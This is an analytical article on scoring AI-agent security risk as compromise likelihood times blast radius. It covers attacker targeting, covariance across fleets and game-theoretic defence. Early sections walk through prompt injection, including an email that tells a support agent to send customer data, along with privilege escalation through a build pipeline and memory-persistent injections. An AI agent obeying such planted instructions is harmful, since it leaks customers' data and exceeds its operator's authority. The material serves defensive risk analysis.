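# Dependence between compromise likelihood and blast radius in AI agents

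## Agents, compromise and the likelihood-times-damage formula

Organisations that run AI agents often score each agent's security risk by multiplying the estimated likelihood that an attacker takes control of it by the estimated damage the attacker could then do. This rule comes from general security practice. Its accuracy depends on how the two estimates are related, because when attackers choose their targets, the likelihood of an attack can depend on the damage it would cause.

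An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or moving money. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) divides an agent into the language model, the tools it can call, the environment where those tools run, and the agent's privileges. Two agents that use the same model can pose very different risks, since one may only be able to read a product catalogue while the other has the credentials for a company's cloud account.

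### How an attacker takes control

An agent is compromised when an attacker gains control over some of what it does. If the agent is built on a language model, the attacker may be able to do this just by writing something the agent will read, without breaking into a server or stealing a password.

A shop might use a support agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders and sends replies. An attacker writes in about a late parcel and, halfway through the message, adds a line telling the agent to look up the last fifty customers and send their names and addresses to a given account "for verification". The agent reads the email as part of its normal work. If the model treats the added line as an instruction, it runs the search and sends the data without anyone at the shop having clicked on anything.

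The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks of this kind. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models are vulnerable because the operator's instructions and the attacker's email reach them as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text models process), and they cannot reliably tell which source an instruction came from.

The same attack email may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so anyone assessing the risk needs a probability. Compromise likelihood, written p, is the probability that an attacker compromises a given agent in a stated period, such as a year. Laboratory tests measure only how often an attack succeeds once it has reached the agent. Goel planted hostile instructions in the files of a code repository and had a small agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, work through the files with no defences in place. In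 nine of ten runs, the agent did something outside its task. Ten runs on one model cannot establish the rate for other agents, and an annual p must also include the chance that an attacker plants the instructions at all.

### What decides the damage

Blast radius, written B, is the damage a compromised agent can do, measured in money where possible. Nominal blast radius counts only the permissions granted to the agent. Effective blast radius also counts what an attacker can reach by using those permissions.

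The shop's support agent can leak any data it can look up, so its blast radius depends first on what that data is. Saved payment details are worth much more to a thief than order numbers. Credentials increase the blast radius further, because an agent often runs in an environment that already holds access keys and network connections, and any command it issues can use them. Goel calls this ambient authority. In one of Goel's scenarios, it makes the effective blast radius much larger than the nominal one. A coding agent works inside an isolated container with few rights of its own, but it is allowed to start the company's automated build-and-release pipeline, which runs with production credentials. An attacker who steers the agent can have it write a script that the pipeline then executes, and so gain rights the agent was never given.

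An agent's tools determine what an attacker can do with the access. A tool that reads records allows theft, a refund tool allows fraud, and a command line allows nearly anything the machine allows. The damage also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. The shop can restore a deleted ticket from a backup, but it cannot recall an email. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, recommends that a human approve irreversible steps, such as deploying code or changing firewall rules, before the agent takes them. McKerchar adds that a hostile instruction stored in an agent's memory loads again in every later session, so one successful email can keep doing harm for months.

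Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent has all three, through its customer records, open inbox and outgoing mail. Removing any one of them prevents this theft. The trifecta only addresses theft, though, and an agent can wipe a database without sending data to anyone. McKerchar cites a broader rule that covers that case, the Agents Rule of Two. It says an agent should have at most two of the following: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things outside itself.

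### From security practice to agent scores

In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a handbook from the US standards agency, risk is typically a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. A function need not be a product, and NIST prescribes no algorithm for combining the values. Multiplying them is the simplest choice, and the result is the multiplicative model: risk equals likelihood times damage. A version with three factors became familiar in US planning against terrorism:

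Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that vulnerability is a conditional probability, the chance that protection fails if an attack occurs. Consequence is the resulting loss. For an AI agent, the compromise likelihood p is threat times vulnerability, and the blast radius B is the consequence.

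People who write about agents have taken over the same vocabulary. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a paper from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, define risk as something that "combines likelihood and severity of a harm", a wording that leaves the arithmetic open. OSSASAI, an open security standard for agentic systems, settles the arithmetic:

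Risk Score = Likelihood × Impact × (1 − Mitigation Factor)

Likelihood here is the average of three ratings between 0 and 1, for the adversary's capability, the access the attack requires and its complexity. Impact runs from 0 to 10. In the standard's worked examples, it is the average of four ratings: how much of the file system the attacker reaches, what the agent can do, how sensitive the data are and how long the attack persists. In one example, a prompt injection runs shell commands. Its likelihood is 0.6 and its impact is 5.5, so with no controls the score would be 3.3, a medium risk. Command restrictions, authentication and sandboxing have a combined mitigation factor of 0.70, which lowers the score to 0.6 × 5.5 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.99, a low risk.

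The 0.6 is an average of ratings with no time period attached, so it is not a 60 percent chance of any particular event. The published scale for access is also reversed, so an attack that needs administrator rights rates as more likely than one that needs only a network connection. That is easy to fix, but the likelihood also leaves out how much an attacker would want this agent rather than another, which is a harder problem. Two agents with the same technical weaknesses get the same likelihood even if one protects nothing of value and the other can pay invoices.

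The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) is a different kind of score, and people can easily mistake it for a product of the same sort. According to Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, it scores production agents, meaning those already in real use, in their default configuration, and it relies on public evidence, not hands-on testing. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives the formula:

AIRQ Score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

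A is the attack surface, meaning how easily an attacker can compromise the agent, and B is the blast radius. Both run from 1 to 10. D stands for defence controls and runs from 0 to 15. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals B. A larger attack surface lowers the score when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

The formula multiplies by blast radius, but a higher AIRQ score is better. An agent with no defences (D = 0), an attack surface of 5 and a blast radius of 9 scores 4.5, which Adversa AI labels medium risk. Cutting its blast radius to 4 lowers the score to 2.0, which Adversa AI labels critical. Adversa AI intends this, because the score measures how much capability an organisation can take on when its defences keep up, and agents that offer little score lower. The score is coherent on those terms, but it cannot stand in for an expected loss. Read that way, it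 would imply that taking permissions away from an undefended agent makes it more dangerous.

Adversa AI also describes A and B as "coupled in practice". Shell access, for instance, counts towards A for how easily an adversary can reach it and towards B for what it allows afterwards. An agent with the full lethal trifecta gets an attack surface score of at least 4.8, however low its other ratings are. Private data and an outgoing channel mostly affect the damage, so in AIRQ some of the features that determine damage also set a minimum exposure score.

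### Why people multiply

The multiplicative model is useful because it needs only two numbers per agent and produces a ranking. For example, a shop's refund agent might have a 2 percent chance of compromise in a year and be able to lose the shop $500,000. Its ticket-sorting agent might have a 10 percent chance and be able to lose it $20,000. The products are $10,000 and $2,000 a year, so the shop would put its next week of security work into the refund agent. A fleet is all the agents whose risk someone is adding up together. When a fleet has several hundred agents, a manager may have time to read only a ranking like this.

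Multiplying likelihood by damage also guards against considering only the worst case and ignoring its probability. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* is the standard behind FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely known method for expressing security risk in money. The Open Group complains that analysts often make this mistake. The product shows that an agent no attacker can reach may deserve less attention than one with an inbox open to anyone, even if the first could do far more damage.

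Perhaps the best argument for the formula is that it separates two jobs. Preventing compromise means filtering inputs and training models to ignore planted instructions. Limiting damage means removing credentials, closing outgoing channels and requiring human approval for payments. Different people usually do this work, and since halving either likelihood or damage halves their product, each team can see how much its work helps. The separation also matches how defenders behave. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft by prompt injection, and notes that the vendors usually responded by closing the route through which stolen data could leave, although hostile instructions could still get in. McKerchar cites a test in which human attackers got past all twelve injection defences, and advises security teams to assume that the model will be compromised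 and deliberately contain the blast radius with controls outside it. OSSASAI partly blurs this separation, since its single mitigation factor combines authentication, which keeps attackers out, with sandboxing, which limits what they can do once in.

### Where the attacker's choice comes in

NIST and The Open Group both allow for attackers who prefer some targets to others. For hostile threats, NIST bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. OSSASAI's likelihood includes capability but not intent or targeting. NIST's targeting scale ranges from adversaries who may have no particular organisation in mind to those who study one organisation through reconnaissance and persistently pursue its high-value or mission-critical information. An assessor who applied this scale carefully would often give a higher likelihood to the agent with more to steal. NIST also describes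 "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a defence by changing their timing, target, resources or method, and lists the benefit to the attacker as one factor in when they do so.

FAIR divides risk into the frequency of loss events and the magnitude of each loss. Frequency depends on how often an attacker comes into contact with an asset, how likely the attacker is to act once in contact, and how likely the action is to succeed. Contact can be random, regular or intentional. The probability of action depends on the value the attacker expects, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. The Open Group says the asset's value also plays a key role in the magnitude of the loss. Value therefore affects both the frequency of loss events, because it motivates attackers, and the size of the owner's loss.

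Yet The Open Group also states that the risk factors "are assumed to be independently identically distributed". "Identically" can hardly be meant literally, since events per year and dollars per event have different distributions. The independence assumption matters more, and it is hard to reconcile with a taxonomy in which the same customer database can both attract a thief and determine the size of the loss. The data's value to the thief and the company's loss can differ, since a stolen list that costs a company millions in fines may sell for very little on a criminal market, but they will often rise and fall together.

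Terrorism analysts encountered the dependence between likelihood and damage years before anyone built agents on language models. *Analysis of Alternatives for Risk Assessment Methodologies and Tools* (Nachtigal, Fruetel and colleagues, 2013) separates adaptive risks, which people cause on purpose, from non-adaptive ones such as hurricanes, whose paths do not depend on what the buildings are worth. The National Research Council pointed out that an intelligent adversary goes where vulnerability and consequence are high, and that when threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another, risk is still some function of the three but no longer their simple product. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had made a similar complaint about correlated components in an abstract reprinted by the trade outlet SecurityInfoWatch (2009).

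The shop can have the same problem with two agents. Suppose a tester sends identical hostile emails to the refund agent and the agent that sorts tickets, and each is compromised once in fifty attempts. The assessor records the same likelihood for both and multiplies it by the damage each could do. But the tester sent both agents the same number of emails, and a criminal looking for money would have no reason to do that. Attackers may most often try the agent that can do the most damage, which would make it more likely to be compromised than the other agent despite their equal test results.

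## When multiplying likelihood by damage gives the right answer

The shop's assessor gave the refund agent and the ticket-sorting agent the same likelihood because the same test emails fooled them equally often. How much that matters depends on what the assessor wants to calculate. For one agent, likelihood times damage gives the expected loss, however closely the two are linked, provided the damage figure is an average over compromises rather than over ordinary days. For a fleet, multiplying average likelihood by average damage works only if the two are uncorrelated across agents. If the shop plans to cut an agent's permissions, it also has to know whether attackers would then lose interest. People who argue about the formula often have different cases in mind.

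### Expected loss for one agent

Imagine a hundred versions of next year for the refund agent. Attackers compromise it in two of them, and the losses are $400,000 and $600,000. The total is $1 million, so the average over all hundred years is $10,000. Multiplying the 2 percent chance of compromise by the $500,000 average loss in the bad years gives the same figure. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

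Expected loss = P(compromise) × E(damage | compromise)

This always holds, because years without a compromise add nothing to the sum. Likelihood and damage don't need to be independent. Even if the attacker picked the refund agent because it can pay out so much, the answer is still $10,000. If attackers can succeed more than once a year, the expected number of compromises replaces the probability, and the damage becomes an average per compromise.

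Bank regulators rely on the same identity. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards, and its *Background note on LGD quantification* (2004) expresses the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default times the expected loss given default (LGD), with both taken under the same economic conditions. The National Research Council objected to the simple product, but granted that analysts could in principle estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence conditionally, to capture the links between them, and still multiply.

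The identity requires B to be the expected damage given a compromise, and B has that meaning from here on. Blast radius often means the most an agent could lose. If the shop usually catches a fraud after $50,000, multiplying by a $500,000 ceiling overstates the expected loss tenfold. Multiplying ratings may sort risks roughly, but it doesn't give an expected loss. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, though only to look up a low, medium or high category. The refund agent can do 25 times as much damage as the ticket-sorting agent, but on that scale its impact rating can be at most three times as high.

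### Damage on an ordinary day

Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices. On nine days in ten, the agent can cost the company $100,000. On the tenth, when the company makes its large payments, it can cost $1 million. An assessor who inspects the agent on random days finds an average possible loss of $190,000. If the chance of compromise is 2 percent a year, multiplying it by that average gives $3,800 a year.

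That is correct if attackers strike on random days. If half of all compromises fall on the large payment days, the average damage per compromise is $550,000 and the expected loss is $11,000. The assessor multiplied correctly but used the average damage across days instead of the average damage across compromises.

The mistake can also rank agents in the wrong order. A second agent with the same 2 percent likelihood might be able to lose $300,000 on any day of the year, for an expected loss of $6,000. The assessor would rank it above the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent's true expected loss is nearly twice as high. Brown and Cox (2011) argue more generally in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that leaving correlations out of the product can reverse the rankings.

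This kind of error is likely when attackers can wait. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose that chance varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day. An attack on a random day would succeed half the time, but an attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.8 will succeed nine times in ten, after an average wait of five days. Estimating "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" therefore requires knowing how patient the attacker is. Damage also depends on patience, since an attacker inside a company's email can wait for the payment run.

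Banks face a version of this problem without any attacker, because borrowers default more often in recessions and lenders may also recover less from each default then. The Basel Committee (2022) therefore requires banks' own estimates of loss given default to be at least the average over observed defaults, and higher where losses worsen in bad periods. If a bank can reasonably expect defaults to be more frequent where the amount owed is larger, it must also add a bigger margin to its estimate of that amount. For agents, the equivalent minimum would be the average damage over recorded compromises. An organisation with only a handful of incidents cannot estimate that average well, so it has to ask what the agent could lose at the moment an attacker would choose.

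In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) tested this mistake by simulating 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent. They split expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the agent's blast radius. An attack occurred in 3 percent of sessions. It raised the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.004 to 0.18, cut the recoverable share of the loss from 85 to 25 percent, and multiplied the agent's reach by 2.5. Multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775, 2.12 times as much. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when the chance of a loss and its size rise together. Nagaraj and Lee chose their inputs for illustration, so the 2.12 is not a measurement of any real agent. The underestimate is more general, because it comes from one event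 making all three factors worse at once.

### A fleet of ten agents

The expected loss of a fleet is the sum of its agents' expected losses. Anyone who knows p and B for every agent can multiply each pair, add up the results and get the right total, even if the agents tend to fall to the same attack. Trouble starts when an organisation only has averages, such as a yearly count of incidents and a typical cost. For n agents, the true total is:

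Sum of pB = n × (mean p × mean B + covariance of p and B)

To find the covariance, take each agent's p minus the mean p, multiply it by that agent's B minus the mean B, and average the results over the fleet. It is positive when the more damaging agents are also the likelier ones to fall, and negative when they are the less likely ones. Multiplying averages leaves it out, so the error is exactly n times the covariance. (The covariance here divides by n. Many spreadsheets also offer a sample version that divides by n − 1, which would make the correction for ten agents too large by a ninth.)

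Suppose a company has nine support agents that can each do $100,000 of damage and one operations agent that can do $5.1 million. The company expects 0.2 compromises a year across all ten agents, so the mean likelihood is 0.02 per agent. The mean damage is $600,000, so the product of averages is 10 × 0.02 × $600,000 = $120,000 a year. Both averages are the same in every row below.

| How compromises fall | p, operations agent | p, each support agent | Expected loss a year | n × covariance |
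|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.02 | 0.02 | $120,000 | $0 |
| In proportion to damage | 0.17 | 0.0033 | $870,000 | +$750,000 |
| Operations agent well defended | 0.002 | 0.022 | $30,000 | −$90,000 |

When an agent's likelihood of compromise is proportional to the damage it could cause, the operations agent accounts for 85 percent of compromises, because it could cause $5.1 million of the fleet's $6 million in possible damage. It then contributes $867,000 to the expected loss, and the nine support agents together contribute $3,000. When the company defends the operations agent well, that agent contributes $10,200 and the support agents together contribute $19,800.

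The product of averages can be too high or too low. The true total would be $20,000, a sixth of the estimate, if every compromise hit a support agent, and $1.02 million, 8.5 times the estimate, if every one hit the operations agent. Someone who knows only the two averages can't tell where in that range the true total falls.

### Where the factor of 7.25 comes from

The $870,000 is 7.25 times the $120,000, and this ratio depends only on how unequal the agents are. If p is proportional to B, each agent's expected loss is proportional to B squared. Dividing the true total by the product of averages then leaves:

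mean of B² ÷ (mean of B)² = 1 + (standard deviation of B ÷ mean of B)²

The coefficient of variation measures relative spread and equals the standard deviation divided by the mean. In this fleet, the operations agent is $4.5 million above the mean and each support agent is $0.5 million below it. With deviations in millions of dollars, the average squared deviation is (4.5² + 9 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 = 2.25, so the standard deviation is $1.5 million. Dividing by the $600,000 mean gives a coefficient of variation of 2.5, and 1 + 2.5² = 7.25.

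Statisticians call this effect size bias. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) introduce it in *Size bias for one and all* with a puzzle about waiting for a bus. Someone who arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap between buses than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the day. Similarly, a compromise drawn at random from this fleet is more likely to involve the operations agent. The average damage per agent is $600,000, but the average damage per compromise is $4.35 million, and 0.2 × $4.35 million is again $870,000.

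If all ten agents could do equal damage, the factor would be 1, and an attacker's preference for more damaging agents would not change the total. The factor is largest in a fleet with many agents that can do little damage and a few that can do a lot.

The product of averages can be too low even when compromises don't rise in exact proportion to damage. An inequality due to Chebyshev, which Arratia and colleagues use, implies that it is never too high if p never falls as B rises. The size of the shortfall depends on the targeting exponent a, where an agent's share of compromises is proportional to B to the power a. With a = 0, every agent is equally likely to be compromised, and the company's expected loss is $120,000, which equals the product of averages. With a = 0.5, an agent with four times the damage gets only twice the compromises, yet the expected loss is about $462,000, nearly four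 times the product of averages. With a = 1, it is $870,000. Raising a to 2 increases it only to about $1,017,000, because the operations agent already accounts for most of the compromises at a = 1.

### What happens when the company cuts the damage

Knowing every p and B gives the right total for today. It does not tell the company what it would gain by taking permissions away from the operations agent, because p may change along with B. For a small change in one agent's damage, the change in its expected loss per dollar is:

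d(pB)/dB = p + B × dp/dB

The first term is the obvious saving. When p is 0.17, removing a dollar of damage saves 17 cents a year. The second term is the saving from attacks that no longer happen because the agent is worth less to attackers, and it applies to all the remaining damage. If p is proportional to the damage B raised to the power a, expected loss is proportional to B raised to the power 1 + a. Halving B then halves the loss when a is 0 and cuts it to a quarter when a is 1. When a is −1, halving B leaves the loss unchanged, which could happen if the company relaxed its defences in step with the fall in damage.

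Suppose the company halves the operations agent's damage to $2.55 million, and compromises occur in proportion to damage. An analyst who holds p at 0.17 would predict that the fleet's expected loss falls from $870,000 to $436,500. If the attackers who lose interest go away, p falls to 0.085 and the expected loss is $219,750. If they instead turn to the support agents, so that the fleet still suffers 0.2 compromises a year, the operations agent's p falls only to about 0.148, each support agent's rises to about 0.0058, and the expected loss is about $382,000. The power rule therefore describes a single agent when the attacks it no longer attracts disappear or move to another company's fleet.

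*MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agentic AI systems, shows how easily an assessment can miss attackers' response to a change in a target's value. It bases likelihood on the attacker's capability and the controls the attacker faces. It considers intent and targeting earlier, when the assessor decides which attackers to include. Making an agent's data less valuable would therefore lower its impact rating but leave its likelihood rating the same, unless the change took an attacker off the list.

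The National Research Council also held that multiplying is not enough for this kind of response, because feedbacks, in which a choice about one factor changes the others, "cannot be represented so simply". It was much more willing to accept the product for natural hazards, where analysts have used it since they forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. Even there, according to the Council's flood table, better protection leads people to build on the flood plain, so a levee that makes floods less likely can make the next one more expensive. Similarly, a company could install a better filter against hostile instructions and then trust the agent with more money.

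Human attackers can respond to the assessment. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks the defender rated most likely now have no chance of happening. The example is artificial, but it shows that an estimate of p can stop being accurate once people act on it.

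### Independence, zero correlation and no causal effect

Independence between likelihood and damage, the condition analysts often cite for multiplying them, is sufficient for the fleet calculation but not necessary. It also does not determine what happens after a change.

Multiplying average likelihood by average damage, then by the number of agents, gives a fleet's correct expected loss exactly when likelihood and damage have zero covariance. This is a weaker condition than independence, which means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. Zero covariance only rules out a straight-line trend. For example, suppose three agents have damage of $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 and likelihoods of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01. Damage completely determines likelihood, so the two are not independent, but their covariance is zero. Multiplying the averages, 0.02 and $200,000, by three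 agents gives the correct total of $12,000.

Likelihood and damage can be correlated even if damage doesn't *cause* attacks. Suppose a company's oldest agents have broad permissions and poor filters because nobody was checking either when the agents were set up. Likelihood and damage would then be positively correlated, and multiplying their averages would understate the total expected loss. But if attackers pay no attention to damage, removing permissions from an old agent doesn't change its p. The company saves only the direct term, an expected p dollars for each dollar of damage removed.

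The reverse case is easier to miss. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that in control systems, such as thermostats, causal effects routinely produce almost no correlation. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by heating more when it is colder outside. The weather affects the room, but the two temperatures are almost uncorrelated because the heating cancels the effect. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the correlation between the outside disturbance and the quantity it directly affected was 0.043, indistinguishable from zero in that set-up, while the correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999.

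A security team's controls can offset attackers' preference for certain agents. Suppose attackers strongly prefer the operations agent, but the team adds controls until each of the ten agents has a 2 percent chance of compromise. The covariance is then zero and the $120,000 total is right. An executive might conclude from these figures that attackers do not care about damage, and cancel the operations agent's extra controls as a waste of money. That agent's likelihood of compromise would then rise, and the expected loss could climb towards $870,000. To find out whether damage attracts attacks, the company would have to look at attempted attacks as well as successful ones, or change an agent's permissions without changing its defences and observe the effect.

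### A correct average with a bad tail

Even a correct expected loss can be a poor guide to how bad a year might get. The ten-agent fleet, with p at 0.02 throughout, has an expected loss of $120,000 a year, and so does a fleet of ten agents that can each do $600,000 of damage at the same likelihood. If compromises are independent, both fleets also have no loss in about 82 percent of years. But the first fleet loses at least $5.1 million in 2 percent of years. The second would need nine compromises in one year to lose that much, which would practically never happen.

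The total also doesn't show whether agents are compromised together. If one flaw led to the compromise of all ten agents at once in 2 percent of years, and there were no other compromises, each agent's p would still be 0.02 and the expected loss would still be $120,000, but the loss in each of those years would be $6 million.

Expected loss reduces risk to one number, which can be the same for a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, preserve the difference by defining risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

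In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, one session in a thousand lost $373,084 or more, about 210 times the true average of $1,775. The worst 1 percent of sessions lost around $166,000 each on average and accounted for more than nine tenths of the expected loss. Attacks triggered the losses in 98 percent of those sessions, although only 3 percent of all sessions involved an attack.

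## How attackers choose which agent to attack

Whether the agents that could do more damage are also more likely to be compromised depends on how attackers choose their targets. In the simplest account, an attacker who can attack only one agent estimates the expected profit from each and attacks the one with the highest, or attacks none if every expected profit is negative.

Expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

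The chance of success applies to a single attempt, while the compromise likelihood p also depends on whether anyone attacks the agent. The gain is what the attacker gets, which can differ from the owner's loss B.

Suppose breaching a small agent yields $50,000, an attempt costs $1,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected profit is 0.10 × $50,000 − $1,000 = $4,000. Breaching a powerful agent yields $1 million, but an attempt costs $10,000 and only one in fifty succeeds, so the expected profit is 0.02 × $1 million − $10,000 = $10,000. The attacker picks the powerful agent even though an attempt on it is one-fifth as likely to succeed. The attacker switches to the small agent only if the chance of breaching the powerful one falls below 1.4 percent, where both offer an expected profit of $4,000.

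If every attacker reasons as above, nobody attacks the small agent, so its p is zero. An assessor who compared only success rates would instead expect it to be compromised five times as often as the other agent.

Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021), in *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, applied a similar rule to an attacker choosing which malware to run on an infected router. They measured how often three detectors caught each kind. The detectors caught software that mines cryptocurrency more often than software that records keystrokes, and the researchers assumed it was also worth less, so no rational attacker would choose it. Ransomware offered the largest payoff but was caught most often. A cautious attacker would choose it only if it was worth more than 64 times as much as the keystroke recorder, while for a risk-seeking attacker 16 times was enough.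 Those multiples depend on how cautious the researchers assumed each attacker to be, but an attacker choosing between agents may also pass up the larger payoff. An attacker who regards $1 million as less than 14 times as good as $50,000 would choose the small agent in the example.

### Cox's objections and the two-level model

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected to assigning a probability directly to what an intelligent attacker will do. Cox wanted analysts to model how the attacker pursues a goal, given what the attacker knows. Cox was criticizing a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used to prioritize protection of critical assets, but most of the objections apply to any score that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence.

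Besides the correlation between the factors, Cox objected that risks estimated with the formula cannot be added together. In the example, an attack would cost the owner an expected $20,000 at the powerful agent or $5,000 at the small one, if the owner loses what the attacker gains. The sum of $25,000 overstates the expected loss because the attacker can make only one attempt. Cox also argued that a defender cannot work out from risk scores how best to spend a budget. An agent with an expected loss of $10,000 a year may need an expensive rebuild to become any safer, while $500 of work might halve a $6,000 expected loss at another. Finally, Cox considered the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence subjective and ambiguous.

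Cox's alternative is a two-level optimisation model. For each defence it could afford, the defender predicts the attacker's best response, and then it chooses the defence that leaves it best off after that response. Say the company that owns both agents can halve the success chance of one of them:

- If it strengthens the small agent, the attacker still prefers the powerful one, and the expected loss stays at $20,000.
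- If it strengthens the powerful agent, the expected profit there drops to zero. The attacker turns to the small agent, and the expected loss is $5,000.

An analyst who assumed that the attacker would stay with the powerful agent would have predicted a loss of $10,000 in the second case. The analyst would also have missed that cutting the success chance from 2 to 1.3 percent is enough to send the attacker to another agent, so the company gains nothing more by cutting it to 1 percent.

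An example that Cox published later with Gerald Brown shows how past data can mislead a defender who ignores the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox invented this record of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

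Both groups of attackers succeed roughly twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A has the better overall record only because elite attackers nearly always used it. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The defender sees only the bottom row, and so wrongly concludes that type A is four times as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens its protection against type A and attackers move to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. A company could make the same mistake with its incident log if skilled attackers have so far concentrated on one kind of agent.

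### The dispute over probabilistic methods

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Brown and Cox quote them as saying that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a pump failure. An analyst who is unsure what an attacker will do can still express that uncertainty as a probability.

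Brown and Cox replied with an example in which the attacker can do research before acting. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if there is no protection. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding. Based on what the defender knows, the attacker would clearly choose plan B, so a defender using a conventional analysis would put all the protection against that plan.

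Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. Four times in ten the answer is no, and the attacker tries plan A instead. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the protection saves 576,000. Brown and Cox's inputs give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect against B only | Split the protection |
|---|---|---|
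| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A when both plans would work.)

A defender that doesn't know which row applies also doesn't know the probability of each attack. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, and here that option is the split. They also describe the last row as the lowest-risk case, because the attacker gives up 28 percent of the time. That seems wrong, because every attack that goes ahead in that case succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 72 percent, compared with 60 percent when the attacker can't find out anything.

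Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They also disputed Ezell's evidence from a US military programme for forecasting crises, which aimed for 80 percent accuracy. An evaluation had found that simple models came close to that largely by assuming current conditions would continue. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict. A company that expects attackers to return to whichever agents they attacked last year could have an equally good record until the attackers choose different agents.

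Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can express uncertainty about an attacker as a probability, which is enough to calculate an expected loss. Brown and Cox correctly argue that this is not enough for deciding where to add defences, but their examples don't support their conclusion that analysts should give up the framework altogether. A counterexample proves that the product can mislead, but not how often or by how much. The two-level model also depends on the defender's information, since a defender who has never heard of the elite attackers would enter the wrong success rates and predict the wrong response.

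The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that the literature generally defines risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In practice, agencies kept all three factors but worried about threat, the least reliable of them. The National Research Council reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant decisions to make its priorities less dependent on guesses about attackers.

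### Stackelberg security games

Cox's two-level model has the structure of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower observes it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with more targets than guards. The defender usually commits to a probability of guarding each target, because an attacker can easily get around a fixed schedule.

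Suppose the company has one reviewer, who can check one of the two agents each day and stop any attack on it. If the reviewer always checks the powerful agent, the attacker attacks the small one and the expected loss is $5,000. If the reviewer instead checks the powerful agent on a random 45 percent of days and the small agent on the rest, an attack on the powerful agent gets past the reviewer 55 percent of the time, so the attacker's expected profit is 0.55 × $20,000 − $10,000 = $1,000. For the small agent it is 0.45 × $5,000 − $1,000 = $1,250. The attacker still chooses the small agent, but the expected loss falls to $2,250.

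The company gains by publishing the 45 percent figure, provided nobody outside knows which agent the reviewer is checking on a given day. An attacker who didn't know about the reviewer would attack the powerful agent, and the expected loss would be $11,000.

The plan has little margin for error. If the company checks the powerful agent 43 percent of the time instead of 45, that agent becomes the more profitable target, and the expected loss rises to $11,400. A company unsure of the attacker's costs would do better to check the powerful agent more than 45 percent of the time and accept a slightly higher loss from the small agent.

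### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

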